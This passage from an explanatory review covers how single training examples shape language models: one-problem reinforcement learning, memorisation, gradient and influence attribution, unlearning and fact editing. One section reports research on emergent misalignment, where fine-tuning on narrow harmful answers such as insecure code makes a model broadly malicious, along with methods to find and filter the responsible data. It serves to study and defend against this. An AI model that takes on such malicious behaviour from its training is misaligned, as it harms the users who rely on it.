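Another possibility is that training makes the model more confident in answers it already favours. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence from experiments with random rewards. Some researchers argue that the training rule favours responses that were already likely, while others find that random rewards don't reliably help and can do harm. Confidence alone can't explain Wang and colleagues' results, because the entropy bonus raised the score to 63.4% by itself, and it makes outputs more varied. Wang and colleagues suspect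 that the bonus also worked by fixing the format.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen models improved under incorrect or random rewards mostly because they had already memorised problems from the maths test MATH500. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards helped consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain from incorrect or random rewards on another maths test, LiveMathBench, and suggests that the gain came from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

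These two papers study incorrect and random rewards rather than training on one problem with a correct answer, but they are a good reason not to rely on MATH500 for Qwen models. Wang and colleagues also tested on a 2025 mathematics competition held after the model's release. Training on the sail problem raised the score on that competition from 4.6% to 7.1%, which is only about six more correct answers in 240 attempts.

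The effect was also much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B. Training on the sail problem raised its average over the six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 51.0% to 79.2% on MATH500 after training on the sail problem. Putting the problem and a worked answer in its prompt instead gave 75.4%, so the model could already do most of this mathematics.

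Later papers also suggest that training on one problem brings out abilities the model already has. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked even better. One problem could hardly have taught the model all those subjects. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that this type of reinforcement learning changes the final distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

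The evidence suggests that the model mainly learned to finish its answers in a usable form. Rewarding correct answers to a suitable problem added a smaller improvement, which may include better use of skills the model already had. There is little evidence that it learned new mathematics.

### Which conditions make a visible change more likely?

The evidence supports six conditions, but some of it comes from deliberate changes to the data or training, and some only from correlations.

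| Condition | Evidence from interventions | Evidence from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Making a keyword less surprising reduced priming; shuffling a passage reduced exact recall | Surprising keywords spread more; exactly memorised sequences were less surprising |
| Learning rate | A higher rate at the time of exposure increased what the model learned | None needed |
| Repetition | Repeated data produced drops in loss that new data did not | Memorised sequences shared more text with other examples |
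| Existing knowledge | Later copies of the same model memorised longer passages | The gain from one maths problem differed between model families |
| Timing | Examples seen just before a cut in the learning rate lasted longer | None needed |
| Competing data | Larger batches reduced exact recall; including known facts reduced errors | None needed |

Timing matters mainly through the learning rate, as in the pretraining experiments. *Octen-WebGR* compared two training runs in which the learning rates after the exposure added up to almost the same total, but the exposure came at 79% of the peak rate in one run and 35% in the other. It concludes that the rate at the time of exposure has its own effect on what the model learns. The model retains an example best if it comes late in training, while the rate is still high enough for the model to learn it.

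*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found a similar effect in an image classifier whose learning rate fell tenfold every 30 epochs. The model forgot examples much more slowly if it was trained on them just before the rate fell.

Existing knowledge can help a model learn a new passage, as Huang and colleagues found when they gave the same texts to copies of a model from different stages of pretraining. But learning new facts can also damage that knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on held-out facts reached 93% early in fine-tuning, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned facts it had not known. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable. This experiment used many new facts, so it doesn't show how much damage a single one would do.

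The rest of the data can limit this damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that a higher proportion of unknown facts in fine-tuning led to more false answers, including some about other kinds of fact. If the training data still contained known facts of the same kind, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones dominated. Without those known facts, accuracy fell sharply even when the proportion of unknown facts was low.

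## Where in the network does one example leave its mark?

Most of the measures so far reduce an example's effect to a single number, such as a fall in loss or a count of bits. Two examples might lower the loss on a test sentence by the same amount, even though one adjusts a neuron that responds to sports news in general and the other helps the model reproduce a single paragraph. Interpretability research, which studies how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, can also show which parts changed and what the changes represent. A language model consists mainly of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, whose units (neurons) process each token separately. Activations are the values that these parts compute for a particular text.

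Comparing two models' final weights doesn't reveal this difference, because in Speck and Shepard's twin runs, random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did.

### Recording each example's gradient

Engineers can record how far each example pushes each weight during training. In one early experiment, researchers did this for small three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia articles. For every example in each batch of 20, they saved the change it made to every weight except those in the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. This took 882 gigabytes of storage. They had first tried saving only the total change for each batch, but saw no relationship between the texts in a batch and the weights that moved.

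They then worked backwards from the weights:

1. At each training step, keep only the 1,000 largest changes, which cover about 0.13% of the weights.
2. For each weight, collect all the texts that caused one of these large changes in it.
3. Look for words that are unusually common in those texts, ignoring any that appear fewer than 20 times.

For one weight, the words included "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "Federer", each 6 to 10 times as common as in the training data overall. Weights belonging to the same neuron often came up together, so the researchers then studied whole neurons. They tested each one by setting its output to zero and checking which of the model's predictions changed.

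One neuron had often changed a lot in response to texts containing the word "war". In places where the model predicted "war" either with this neuron on or with it off, switching it off changed the prediction 56% of the time. The new prediction was typically "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing that word. Its activations on "war" looked much like those of neighbouring neurons, so studying the finished model's activations would probably have missed it. But the test had no good control. Predictions of "film" and "road" changed about as often (57% and 52%), although the gradients had not linked either word to this neuron. The neuron clearly affected many words, but the evidence for a special link to "war" is weak. The method did better on another neuron. Switching that one off changed predictions for 28 words, 18 of which the gradients had already linked to it.

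The method suggested words for 46 neurons, and switching them off supported some kind of link for 23, about 2% of the neurons in the models. All 23 were in the last layer. In an early layer, switching off one neuron changed the predictions for about 330 different words, almost none of which the gradients had picked out. The researchers found no way to interpret the changes in attention heads. Keeping only the largest changes also misses anything that an example spreads thinly over many weights. The largest changes may not even be the ones that store a text, since Sun and colleagues could undo them without losing most of the memorisation. The method also pools many texts for each neuron, so it can find a theme such as sport but not the mark of one article.

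Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use directions in weight space instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. They choose directions of high curvature at several points in training, and then split the change in each example's loss among them. To a first approximation, the share of one direction is

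slope of the example's loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it.

Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −3 along direction A and 5 along direction B, and the weights move by 0.2 along A and 0.1 along B. The move along A contributes −0.6 to the change in loss and the move along B contributes +0.5, so the loss falls by only 0.1, and an ordinary loss curve would hide both larger changes. The researchers tested this breakdown by direction on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the predicted digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions in the answer. Grouping them by their loss curves along separate directions also revealed the skill of carrying a 1.

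This tool is more flexible than looking at neurons. However, the shares show how the model got better at an example, not what training on that example contributed, because every example in the batch moves the weights.

### Locating memorised paragraphs

Another approach starts with text that a trained model can recite and looks for the parts of the model that make this possible. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, did this for GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them, which they counted as memorised. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

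They calculated the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens and recorded its largest entry in each component of each layer. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as we'd expect for text that the model already predicts well. Their gradients were also more concentrated in the lower layers, near the input, while the other paragraphs had larger gradients in the higher layers.

To isolate what was specific to memorised text, Stoehr and colleagues then took the gradient of an objective that rewards a higher loss on a memorised paragraph and penalises changes in the model's predictions on other paragraphs. The one component that stood out in both calculations was a weight matrix in attention head 2 of layer 1.

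Training with the combined objective can also make the model forget memorised text. Ten steps of training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more of this text than training all the weights, and damaged the other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% did not work. Replacing a memorised ending with a different one was harder than removing it.

When the model is about to produce the first new token, this head attends mostly to the rarest words in the paragraph, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". Across paragraphs, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received from this head was −0.97. Rare words also affected the recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the single word "email" with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the part it had to produce. Stoehr and colleagues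 suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

However, the head attends to rare words in all kinds of paragraphs, so it may be a general-purpose part that the model also needs to recite memorised text. The published examples of memorised text are mostly boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms and a notice about baseball trademarks, and the most common paragraph in the collection appears 40,382 times in the training data. The experiment therefore probably did not locate the effect of a single exposure.

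### Separating recitation from general skills

More recent work looks for weights used for memorised texts in general, without locating each text separately. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that if a model has memorised an example exactly, a small change to its weights in the right direction will sharply raise its loss on that example. These sharp directions differ between examples, so they look flat when averaged over the data. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction that all the examples share, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average of 1.

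Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature with K-FAC, the approximation used for influence functions, and removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers in OLMo 2 7B. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. After an earlier method, which had to train on examples of the text to remove, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

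The effect on other tasks varied a lot:

| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Facts about common subjects mostly survived, while accuracy on the rarest kind, naming a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. So besides holding recited passages, the flat directions also seem to support skills that depend on narrow, precise calculations, whether or not the model has memorised the individual answers.

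An image model gave a clearer result. The researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels, so they knew exactly what it had to memorise. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true class for 10.5%. After the edit, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model had evidently learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels were overriding that knowledge. This is good evidence that memorisation and general skill can occupy partly separate directions in the same weights, but it doesn't show which direction belongs to which example.

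### Which examples strengthen a concept?

The training examples that a standard influence function ranks highest for an output often share its wording more than its meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead ask which examples strengthen a concept inside the model. Here a concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, such as a direction that indicates malicious answers. If a(x′) are the activations on a text x′, the strength of the concept is the dot product v · a(x′). Putting this strength in place of the loss in the influence function gives

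change in strength per unit of extra weight on z ≈ −∇(v · a(x′)) · H⁻¹ g(z),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H and g(z) are the Hessian and the gradient of the training example, as before. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which only reverses the sign of the scores.)

This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so they also derive two shortcuts. Both ignore the curvature and the way in which changes to the weights carry over from one text to another. What remains is a comparison of activations:

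| Method | What it calculates | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for an output | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of a concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Concept strength on the training answer, minus its strength on the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Concept strength on the training answer | 57 seconds |

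The times for the two slow methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian. If the concept has a strength of 5.0 on a training answer and 4.8 on the answer the model would have given anyway, the vector filter scores the example at 5.0 and the projection difference scores it at 0.2. The score of 0.2 is a better guide to how much the model could learn from the example.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. Their four datasets covered political opinions, medical advice, code and school maths, and half the answers in each were harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" direction, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained, and had another language model score the results. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B.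 In some cases, training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples made the model more malicious than training on all of them. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%.

The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, where a wrong sum doesn't look malicious even if training on it has a bad effect. But on a real collection of conversations with only a few toxic examples, the vector filter did best overall. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on the full dataset, and cut the average "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

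Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training data using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each active on only a few texts. For a malicious answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. Such a list helps explain what the influential examples have in common, which a single influence score cannot do. But the retraining tests always removed large groups of examples, so they don't show whether the score for any one example is accurate.

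The same idea can trace the origin of a component instead of a concept. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied it to induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor" when "Mrs" appears again. Chen and colleagues replaced the loss in the influence function with a measure of how well a head does this, and used only that head's weights. They then ranked the training examples from the period when such heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights.

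The top-ranked examples were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish. Dropping up to 10% of the examples, starting with the highest ranked, delayed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The models still ended up with heads of similar strength. Even when Chen and colleagues randomly ignored 95% of the examples during this period, the heads continued to develop. No single example was decisive, because the model could learn the same thing from many others. The scores leave out indirect effects, such as an example that improves an earlier head on which the induction head depends.

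### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from activations

Fine-tuning can leave a trace that researchers can read without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. To interpret the average difference, they found the words it makes the model predict. They also added it to the activations while the model wrote, which led a model trained on false facts about baking cakes to produce recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

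To measure how informative the results were, they gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. The agent, which could also ask the models five questions, identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences identified it for 39%.

The trace probably arises because every training document shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that theme whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replacing it with the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and lowered the loss on general text in two of them.

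One article in a varied training set would be very unlikely to leave a trace that could be read this way. The false-fact datasets in the mixing experiments had 40,000 documents each, and the average difference reflects what those documents have in common, not what any one of them contributed. Adding just one unrelated document for every ten greatly weakened the trace, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Training many times on a single text, as Sun and colleagues did, is even narrower than training on a false-fact dataset and might leave a readable trace, but Minder and colleagues did not test this.

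### A component that responds to a text may not store it

A component can matter when a model recalls a text even if training did not store the text there. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a = 1 and b = 3, and its output is a × b × x. It takes one training step on x = 1 with a target of 4, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is −3 for a and −1 for b, so a rises to 1.3, b rises to 3.1, and the output goes from 3 to 4.03.

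Three reasonable tests give different answers. Most of the change is in a, which moved three times as far as b. Setting either weight to zero destroys the output, so both look equally important. Lowering b alone to 2.31 brings the output back to 3, which removes the example's effect without changing a.

Experiments on real models have found a similar gap. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that bring the answer back carry the information. For each fact, they also edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this for several layers.

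Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well an edit there would work. For edits to layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and for most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and the tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points. Average edit scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Erasing or strengthening a fact, instead of replacing it, gave similar results. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes.

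This weakens some of the earlier evidence about location. Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights where a small change would do most to make the model forget, so it isn't surprising that training those weights worked well, and this doesn't show that the memorised paragraphs were stored there. When they copied activations between runs on original and altered paragraphs, a method similar to causal tracing, the results pointed to other components.

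A more direct test would use twin runs, one trained on the example and one not. Researchers could copy the weights of one component at a time from the first model into the second and see which components transfer the effect. They would have to do this soon after the exposure, before the two sets of weights drifted apart for reasons unrelated to the example. Minder and colleagues came closest when they put part of the original model's activations back into a fine-tuned one, but they measured the effect of a whole dataset.
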